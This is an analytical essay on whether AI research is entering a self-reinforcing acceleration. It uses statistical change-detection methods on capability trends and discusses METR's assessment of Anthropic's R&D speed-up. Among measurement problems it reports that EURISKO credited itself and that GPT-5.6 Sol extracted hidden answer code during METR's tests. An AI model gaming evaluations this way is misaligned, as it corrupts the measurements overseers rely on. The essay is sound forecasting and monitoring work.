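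Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents available in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a professional could in a week, or perhaps a month. Running the agents again wouldn't repeat the gain. These estimates are rough, and newer agents may find improvements that these agents can't. The basic model also leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers and the possibility that human discoveries would let agents find further improvements.

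The apple-picking analogy also allows for a takeoff if picking apples makes the robot taller. Suppose each extra centimetre of reach exposes enough apples to make the next robot 1.2 centimetres taller. Each generation then gains more height than the last. If the figure is 0.8 centimetres, the gains shrink, and an initial gain of one centimetre grows to only five in total. The figure depends on how many apples grow at the height the robot has just reached, so progress could accelerate in a dense part of the tree and stall in a sparse one. Nobody knows how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of today's agents.

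### Five failures and Laplace's rule

AM, EURISKO, architecture search, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve could count as five trials, all of which failed to produce a takeoff. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success in the next trial as

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2),

where s is the number of successes in n trials. The rule assumes that, before any trials, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. With no successes in five trials, it gives one in seven, or about 14%.

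Most of that 14% comes from the starting assumption, which would have given AM a 50% chance of taking off. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, lowers the estimate to 8%.

It is also unclear what should count as a trial. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Not all of them describe a new program, but a forecaster could treat each one as a failed trial. By the second quarter of 2026, such papers were appearing at a rate of about 2,000 a year. A forecaster could also count the years since AM. If there are k trials in the coming year, the chance of at least one success is k ÷ (n + k + 1):

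| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Chance for the next trial | Trials in the coming year | Chance of a takeoff in the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known program | 5 | 14% | 2 | 25% |
| A year since 1976 | 50 | 1.9% | 1 | 1.9% |
| A research paper | 1,250 | 0.08% | 2,000 | 62% |

The same history and the same rule give probabilities from 2% to 62%, so none of these figures is useful for pricing a takeoff. Counting more failures doesn't make a takeoff this year look less likely, because it also means counting more attempts in the year ahead.

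### Why these were not repeated trials

Laplace's rule treats trials like repeated tosses of the same coin, but these programs weren't independent. Lenat eventually found a poor match between the search and the code in AM. The same problem held back EURISKO, which he built to fix AM, for years. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both relied on language models from the same period. If several programs failed for the same reason, their failures provide little more evidence than a single failure would.

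The programs also differed in how likely they were to take off. A failure is informative only if the program had a reasonable chance of success in a world where takeoff is possible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that AI of roughly the current kind can produce a takeoff. Architecture search couldn't have produced one, so its failure leaves the 10% unchanged. The failure of five independent programs would lower it to about 8% if each had a 5% chance of success in such a world, and to 0.3% if each had a 50% chance. The smaller reduction seems closer to the truth, because most of these programs automated a narrow search in which people had chosen the goal, the options and the test of success.

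Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement, meaning that a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. They distinguish it from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers they survey describe the bounded kind.

Setting up such a search can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

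The record is still good evidence that returns diminish when an important part of the system stays fixed. AM ran short of useful heuristics, architecture search had little to gain within its list of options, and the Darwin Gödel Machine depended on an unchanging language model. Larger gains became possible when people changed the fixed part, as Lenat's team did by reorganising heuristics and Anthropic did by training a better model. The record also counts against the idea that a program will accelerate suddenly once it can edit itself, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that could change the fixed parts too.

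A current AI system would differ from these programs if it could do the work that people did for them, such as choosing problems, designing evaluators and training the next model. It would also need to improve most of the research process, because a gain confined to 5% of the process can't save more than 5% of the total. Companies have automated some of this work, but Chen and colleagues say choosing research directions still depends on people.

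In some ways, AI research suits automated discovery better than AM's mathematics did. Lenat recommended fields that people had barely explored, where a program could run experiments and there were too many possibilities to check by hand. AI research fits this description fairly well, although its largest experiments are very expensive.

The Darwin Gödel Machine made all its own modifications but produced only ordinary gains, so a high share of automated work wouldn't be enough to show that a system had begun a sudden acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty suggest a stricter condition, that each generation of AI must improve the next, without human input, by more than the previous generation improved it. If ability is measured by time horizon, each doubling would have to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. The tests would also have to stay outside the system's control, or it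 could raise its scores without improving, as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic did.

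## How soon a change would show in the capability record

Break tests are applied to a finished record, but a forecaster who wants a warning has to decide after each new score whether the drift has changed or the latest models scored well by chance. Statisticians call this sequential detection, and factories have long used it to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment.

### How much one year's gain can tell

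The basic tool is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed gain under the new process divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the drift may have risen from 15 to 30 ECI points a year, with normal noise and a volatility of 5. A gain of 25 points in a year is about 4.5 times as probable under the new drift as under the old. A gain of 20 points favours the old drift by the same factor.

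To combine several years, the forecaster multiplies the ratios or, more conveniently, adds their logarithms. For a random walk, the natural logarithm of the ratio for a year with gain g is

ℓ = (δ ÷ σ²) × (g − m),

where δ is the rise in drift, σ is the volatility and m is the midpoint between the two drifts, here 22.5. Each point above 22.5 therefore adds 0.6 units of evidence for the new drift, and each point below subtracts 0.6. One unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 4.6 units multiply them by 100.

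If the drift really has risen, the average gain is δ ÷ 2 above the midpoint, so the evidence grows on average by

δ² ÷ (2σ²)

each year. With a rise of 15 points and a volatility of 5, that is 225 ÷ 50, or 4.5 units, and odds of 100 to 1 take about a year. Because the rise is squared, small changes take much longer to detect:

| Rise in drift (points a year) | Evidence per year | Average time to reach 100 to 1 |
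|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 units | 9 years |
| 7 | 1 unit | 4.7 years |
| 15 | 4.5 units | 1 year |
| 30 | 18 units | 3 months |

The change in the second row is about as large as the one that Epoch AI dated to April 2024. The wait depends as much on volatility as on the rise in drift. For a rise of 15 points, a volatility of 4 would cut the wait to about eight months, while the 11.4 that Farmer and Lafond's cost data suggest would extend it to more than five years.

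These are averages, and luck can delay the evidence. After a year at the doubled drift, there is about a one in fifteen chance that the scores will fit the old drift better. In a random walk, more frequent scores don't reveal a change sooner, because each monthly gain carries only a twelfth as much evidence as a yearly one. They do help average out errors in the benchmarks.

The forecaster's starting opinion matters too. Someone who initially gave a doubling of the drift a 2% chance should raise that to about 67% after seeing evidence that favors it by 100 to 1.

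### The CUSUM rule

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows when the change might have begun. Without that date, a forecaster who added up all the evidence from the start of the record would detect the change late. Ten ordinary years before the change would subtract 45 units of evidence on average, and the new drift would need another ten years to cancel them.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

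S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ℓ(t)).

The alarm goes off when the total, S, passes a chosen threshold, h. Suppose the ECI gains 14, 17, 29 and 31 points in four successive years. S stays at zero for the first two years, rises to 3.9 in the third and reaches 9.0 in the fourth. If h is 4.6, the alarm goes off in the fourth year.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that, if nothing has changed, the average wait for a false alarm with a threshold of h is at least e^h observations. At a threshold of 4.6, that minimum is about 100 observations, which is 100 years with yearly scores but only a little over eight years with monthly scores. Guaranteeing 100 years with monthly scores requires a threshold of 7.1, which lengthens the typical delay by only seven months, from about 12 months to 19.

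Better statistical methods can't remove the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies change-detection theory to errors in AI-generated text, gives the classical limit. If a rule averages at least γ observations between false alarms, it needs about ln(γ) ÷ D observations to detect a change, where D is the average evidence per observation after the change. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms.

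However, that proof assumes that the forecaster knows both the old process and the new one. An alarm set for a drift of 30 gains no evidence on average from a drift of 22.5, which is halfway between 30 and the old drift of 15. On the feedback path used earlier, the drift grows by half each year, so the first year's expected gain is 22.5 points and the alarm would tend to miss that whole year. The second year's expected gain of 33.75 points adds nearly 7 units of evidence, enough to set off the alarm.

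### Telling a faster trend from feedback

Once the alarm has gone off, the forecaster still has to work out what kind of change has occurred. The evidence for feedback over a doubled drift depends on the squared gap between the gains they predict:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, doubled drift | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected gain, feedback | 22.5 | 33.75 | 50.6 |
| Evidence added if feedback is real | 1.1 units | 0.3 units | 8.5 units |
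| Total evidence | 1.1 units | 1.4 units | 9.9 units |
| Typical odds for feedback | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 20,000 to 1 |

The second year adds almost no evidence for telling feedback from a doubled drift, because both predict nearly the same gain that year. By then, a forecaster who compares the feedback path with the old drift has odds of about 3,500 to 1 that something has changed, but only about 4 to 1 that the change is feedback rather than a doubled drift. Clear evidence of feedback comes in the third year, when the feedback path is already gaining points more than three times as fast as before.

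The odds of 20,000 to 1 are also too favourable to feedback, because the only faster trend considered is one with a drift of exactly 30 points a year. With the constant drift that best fits the three gains, about 36 points a year, the odds for feedback fall to about 3,000 to 1. Two successive changes in the growth rate, such as those caused by two increases in research budgets, could fit the gains even better.

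### Why fat tails delay recognition

Heavy tails make a 45-point year far more probable without any change of process, so such a year is weaker evidence of a change. Suppose the ECI gains 35 points in a year, and the forecaster wants to know whether the drift has tripled from 15 to 45. Under normal noise with a volatility of 5, the gain is two standard deviations below the new drift and four above the old one, which favours the new drift by about 400 to 1. If the noise instead follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 5, the same gain favours the new drift by only about 7 to 1.

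Even a gain of exactly 45 points, which matches the tripled drift perfectly, isn't conclusive. It favours the tripled drift by about 66 million to 1 under normal noise, but by 170 to 1 under the Student-t. With the Student-t, no single year can give odds much above 190 to 1. The odds start to fall once the gain exceeds about 47 points, because either drift then needs a big shock to explain it. A 75-point year favours the tripled drift by only 14 to 1.

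For a drift that has doubled to 30, the Student-t lowers the average evidence from 4.5 units a year to about 2. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 then takes about two years and four months instead of one year. Most of the extra delay comes from the Student-t's greater width rather than its shape, since narrowing it to a standard deviation of 5 cuts the wait to about 15 months. The wider distribution also makes feedback harder to distinguish from a doubled drift. Three years of feedback typically give odds of about 45 to 1 instead of 20,000 to 1.

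The slower response is useful when the surprise is an outlier. Under normal noise, a single 45-point year adds 13.5 to the CUSUM total for a doubled drift. That is far above the threshold, and two ordinary years would not cancel it. Under Student-t noise, the same year gives odds of only about 11 to 1 for a doubled drift, and one ordinary year afterwards more than cancels them. A forecaster who expects outliers will raise fewer false alarms but will also be slower to recognise a new mechanism.

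### A test on simulated AI progress

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an acceleration would show up in benchmark scores. They used simulated data, so they knew when progress had sped up. A typical simulation had 30 benchmarks and 600 AI models spread over about ten years. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, the pace they had measured in real models, until a date such as the start of 2027, and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. The benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady pace.

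They added normally distributed noise, tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and kept only scores within certain bounds, such as 5% to 95%. Their method then estimated the models' capabilities from these scores and fit two lines to the leading models, without being given the location of the bend. It counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was more than a set number of times as steep as the first.

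With realistic noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when all models sped up. Larger accelerations took about as long to detect. Noise had the largest effect on the delay, and increasing it eightfold made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method's two to three months is the time to weak evidence of an acceleration, while the random walk calculation's year is the time to odds of 100 to 1. In simulations with steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54%. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would therefore multiply the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6. That is roughly one unit of evidence, which the random walk calculation also gives in a little under three months,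 so the two results are closer than they look.

The agreement is partly luck, because the simulation and the random walk have different kinds of noise. In the simulation, each model's error is separate, so the errors average out when companies release 60 models a year. In a random walk, each shock permanently shifts the level, so the shocks don't average out. If real progress behaves more like a random walk, releasing more models would help much less than it does in the simulation.

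The assumption of normal noise may also be too optimistic. Ho and colleagues checked the scatter in the real data, and three of the four tests found a significant departure from a normal distribution. They call their detection method ad hoc. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and trying better methods from sequential testing.

### Scores arrive late

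All these delays are counted from when capability changes, and the change takes longer to reach the public record because someone must first publish a score. Companies use new models internally before they release them. METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic relied partly on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training those models between July and October.

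The faster period began in October 2025, about thirteen months before METR's estimate of the speed-up came out. Even with access to internal data, METR's 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis.

Official warnings can also be late. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, says it is plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

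Testing adds at least one to two weeks to the delay, because METR makes about a thousand runs to measure a time horizon, restarts those that break and has people check suspicious results. It also skips some important models. Testing is a small part of the total delay, but as progress speeds up, more of it happens during a delay of the same length. Six months of progress is 7.5 points at the old drift and about 25 in the third year of the feedback path.

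### When models outgrow the tests

Benchmarks become worse at measuring progress as scores approach 100%. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 98.2% to only 99.3%. A few faulty questions could hide the second change. Newer, harder benchmarks help, but few models have done well on them yet, so their difficulty is uncertain.

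METR's time horizon has the same problem. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model can do most of the longest tasks, the crossing point depends on very few results or lies beyond the longest tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, Understanding AI gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or about fifteen months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

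In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If time horizons double every four months, a model with a 12-hour time horizon is less than two months behind one with a 16-hour time horizon. True time horizons of 20 and 200 hours could produce nearly the same measurement. A forecaster who recorded both as 16 hours would think that progress had stopped, and the CUSUM total would fall back to zero even though progress was accelerating.

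Small errors in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the March 2026 correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less. Such an error changes the trend's slope as well as its level, so it looks like a change in drift.

Cheating by models can also distort the capability record. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Counting such runs as successes could make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't, while counting them as failures could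 hide a real acceleration.

METR updated its tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. This should raise the ceiling, but the forecaster has to check whether the new tasks caused any change in the trend. Difficult tasks can also have a floor. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models could improve a great deal at this and still score zero until one produced a useful design.

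Revenue has no such ceiling, and new figures appear often, but they can also give false alarms. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does. Even if the ECI's drift doubled, the three months in Todd's title would typically produce odds of only about 3 to 1.

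## What measurements inside AI companies show about feedback

Researchers test ideas, train a model using the ones that work, and then measure its capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that by the time a benchmark trend speeds up, the research behind it has already happened. Measurements of the research itself, such as how much code AI writes or which projects it runs, can therefore change months before benchmark scores do.

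These measurements mostly count activity rather than progress, and ten times as much code doesn't mean ten times as many good ideas. But a forecaster also needs them to separate AI's help from the effects of growing compute, data and staff.

### What doubled at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

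Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which the models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast. The doubling refers to this rate of improvement, not to researchers' productivity or the amount of work that AI does.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent trend as 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If AECI scores follow a random walk with a volatility of 5 points, a 29-point year favours the faster drift over the old one by 40 or 50 to 1 under normal noise. Under the Student-t noise used earlier, the odds are only about 12 to 1. Both figures flatter the faster drift, because they use the value that best fits the year's gain.

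The result is much weaker when METR includes models from other developers, which lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. If the earlier rate was again 15 points a year, a year at 1.4 times that rate gives odds of only about 2 to 1 for a faster drift. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. It also seems possible that the other companies sped up less.

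METR's comparison could overstate the speed-up in other ways. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make a return to normal progress look like an acceleration. But METR may be underestimating the current pace if automating more research tasks is speeding progress up again.

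### A bigger model or a faster trend?

Some of the rise could come from one outlier, Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the line, within its margin of error.

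This fits a one-time gain from building a larger model, with the rest of Anthropic's progress continuing as before. It also suggests that Mythos hadn't yet sped up the development of other models much, although Opus 4.7 may have come too soon to benefit.

The three unreleased models are evidence against a pure outlier, but dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. In that case, the change would be partly an outlier and partly a shift in the growth rate, much like the change in 2024.

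The unreleased models also provide less evidence than three separate models would. Two of the internal scores share dates with public models, and dprkay infers that they come from different versions of the same underlying models. If so, their errors are probably related, and a lucky result for one would tend to appear in the other.

### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic has redacted the compute data, but a rough calculation supports the claim. Using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 ECI points for a 2.7-fold rise in compute, an extra 14 points a year would require the annual growth factor for compute to be nearly nine times as large. A company that had been increasing its training compute 4.5-fold each year would have to increase it almost 40-fold.

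Other causes are harder to rule out. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR doesn't think these can explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The 80% applies only to the extra progress. If the old rate was 15 points a year and the new one is 29, AI's added help accounts for roughly 11 of the extra 14 points, and other causes for about 3. Without that added help, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress actually became only 1.4 times as fast, AI's added help would account for about 5 points.

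METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The steady slope since then is somewhat puzzling, because progress should have kept speeding up if AI's contribution grew over the year and the other causes remained. The data may be too noisy to show further acceleration, or the other causes may have faded as AI's help increased.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to expect the second possibility. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so maintaining the higher speed takes more and more research effort. Anthropic can't hire people quickly enough to supply that effort, so AI's contribution has to keep growing. On this account, feedback is real but has so far mostly sustained the faster trend rather than steepened it.

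Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing the causes could help other companies speed up too. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about feedback, and people within METR disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

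### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Better algorithms and more training compute both contribute to capability. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency must rise by a factor of

2 + (growth rate of compute ÷ growth rate of efficiency),

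where both rates are logarithmic. If compute and efficiency previously contributed equally, the growth of efficiency has to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, so that

research speed = √labour × √experiment compute.

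If experiment compute stays the same, tripling research speed takes nine times as much labour. One estimate, which allows for improvements becoming harder to find, is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if each experienced ten days for every day that passes outside.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on her assumptions. If labour had an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5, tripling research speed would take about 4.3 times as much labour. With her original exponent of 0.5, it would take 4.5 times as much instead of nine if experiment compute had doubled relative to its old trend. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't be evidence that AI did.

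### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Cotra notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this is twice what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

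METR considers these polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait for a colleague to review it or for computers to run an experiment.

The meaning of a productivity multiple is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition, under which a fourfold gain means the company would be equally happy with its present AI systems or with staff who had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. It says the AI systems of the time were very unlikely to be this useful. Someone who finishes a particular coding task in a quarter of the time might sincerely report a fourfold gain, although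 coding is only part of the job.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of its effect today, but it does show how misleading self-reports can be. *wunan's shortform* cites the experiment as a reason to doubt an Anthropic survey in which the heaviest users reported a median twofold gain.

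In May 2026, METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys. Anthropic's February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording was likely to affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

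The larger problem was in Anthropic's argument, which METR said overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A model could do this by making researchers faster, even if it couldn't replace any of them. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It asked Anthropic for better surveys and for indicators that would give an earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see.

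Even if the latest reports are accurate, they don't clearly show a self-sustaining acceleration. The threshold for that is 15% more research effort per ECI point, and at that rate a twelvefold gain corresponds to about 18 points of progress. The 9% estimate already spanned 16 points, and the newest internal models are probably well over 18 points above its starting model. If the gap is 25 points, the twelvefold gain is about 10% per point, which is below the threshold.

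The recent doubling of reported productivity gives a similar result. At the current pace, AECI rises 7 to 10 points in three or four months, so a doubling over that time means productivity grows 7% to 10% per point. These figures also cover only labour, while the threshold applies to total research effort, including compute. AI could therefore account for most of a doubled pace of progress without being able to keep accelerating progress on its own.

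### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared software, in May 2026. That figure alone doesn't show how much faster the company works. If AI took over 80% of the coding but no one finished sooner, research would go no faster.

The quantity of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that under every model he considered, this increase implies researchers became more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

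How much extra code speeds up research depends on how researchers use it. If every project needs a fixed amount of code, eight times as much code means eight times as many projects. The gain is smaller if researchers use more code per project because it has become easier to produce. For example, suppose coding and other work contribute equally to research, as labour and experiment compute do in Cotra's formula. If code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, research increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

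Kwa also has to assume that the new code is as useful and concise as the old. This may be the weakest step, since AI makes it easy to produce long programs and tools that people wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write. If only a quarter of the new code is as useful as the old, the amount of useful code has doubled rather than risen eightfold, and the same formula gives a gain of 1.4 times.

### The research that Claude leads

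In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. This measure is closer to the proposed mechanism than the amount of code is, because it covers who directs the work.

However, AI's share of research projects can rise because it does extra work of little value. Suppose people at a company carry out 100 research projects, and AI then leads another 35 small ones that nobody would have had time for. AI now leads 26% of the projects, but people do the original 100 as before. If the 35 produce nothing useful, progress hasn't sped up. To detect feedback, a forecaster would need to weight the projects by how much they improved the next model.

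thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. With only six months between the two figures, the date depends mostly on the curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 50% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is more usual for the spread of a new technology, reaches 50% in early October 2026 and 90% by late January 2027. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the remaining work is much harder to hand over.

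The remaining work does seem different in kind. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but is still much worse at judging which goals to pursue. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, although there were signs that its independent work would soon matter more.

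METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would clearly prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, so it isn't confident in this conclusion. Judgement could still limit research even if none of these inputs does.

### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models improve, includes a formal threshold for AI-driven acceleration. One of the two ways Zinner describes to meet it is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says such a model is not close.

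The other is a doubled pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline. The baseline reflects both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has achieved without such help. This makes it harder to meet the threshold just by recovering from a slow period. Automated research must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

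The last condition comes closest to a test for feedback. A drift that doubled and then stayed constant would not meet it, even if AI had caused the whole increase. But the condition doesn't require the acceleration to be self-sustaining, because it allows staff and compute to keep growing.

Estimates of the pace of progress have risen quickly. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reported a pace at least 1.5 times the old rate. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and METR estimated 1.9 times about six weeks after the first card. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models, so it doesn't show that progress sped up by another 12% between those two estimates.

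Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR reviewed a private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR considered the public version an understatement. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR's later estimate has a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful.

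On 10 November, Anthropic said in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet it. The policy allows this because it counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Zinner considers this sensible, since waiting for benchmark results could delay the decision too long, but notes that Anthropic didn't publish the forecasts it relied on.

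The determination is a useful warning, because Anthropic presumably knows more than outsiders do and companies usually gain little from announcing that they have reached a danger threshold. But it adds little public evidence about feedback, because without the forecasts, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic expects a fast but fairly steady pace or one that keeps rising.

### Flat results at OpenAI

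Anthropic is only one company, and the slow progress that Naam found on OpenAI's own research tasks is evidence against the same feedback there. If newer models were taking over research at OpenAI, they should have been improving faster at these tasks.

This is a useful challenge because the tasks come from real research, where progress matters most for feedback. It also fits METR's warning that AECI may overstate improvement outside well-specified tasks. But a model can help a lot with parts of a task without completing all of it. If AI went from doing two parts of a ten-part project to doing eight, researchers would save a lot of time, but the success rate on complete projects could stay at zero.

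Flat results are therefore stronger evidence against imminent full automation than against a large speed-up from AI assistance. To test Naam's argument, a forecaster would need to know how long people take to finish the same tasks with and without AI.

OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its models over time, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI urged other companies to publish the same figures and suggested using them to monitor the pace of progress.

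Perplexity remains informative even after models can answer most of the questions on a benchmark. But it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, so it misses later improvements from reinforcement learning. It also falls when companies use more compute, so a forecaster looking for feedback would need to compare models trained with the same amount.

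### Data that could reveal feedback

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for three kinds of data. The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies. Public estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, but this figure leaves out improvements that matter only for larger models.

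The second is the share of their research budgets that companies spend on each of people, data, experiments and running AI systems for research. These shares help show how much each input matters. In a formula like Cotra's, doubling the speed of research through labour alone would take four times as much labour if labour accounted for half of the effect, but 16 times as much if it accounted for only a quarter. The third is a direct measure of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced.

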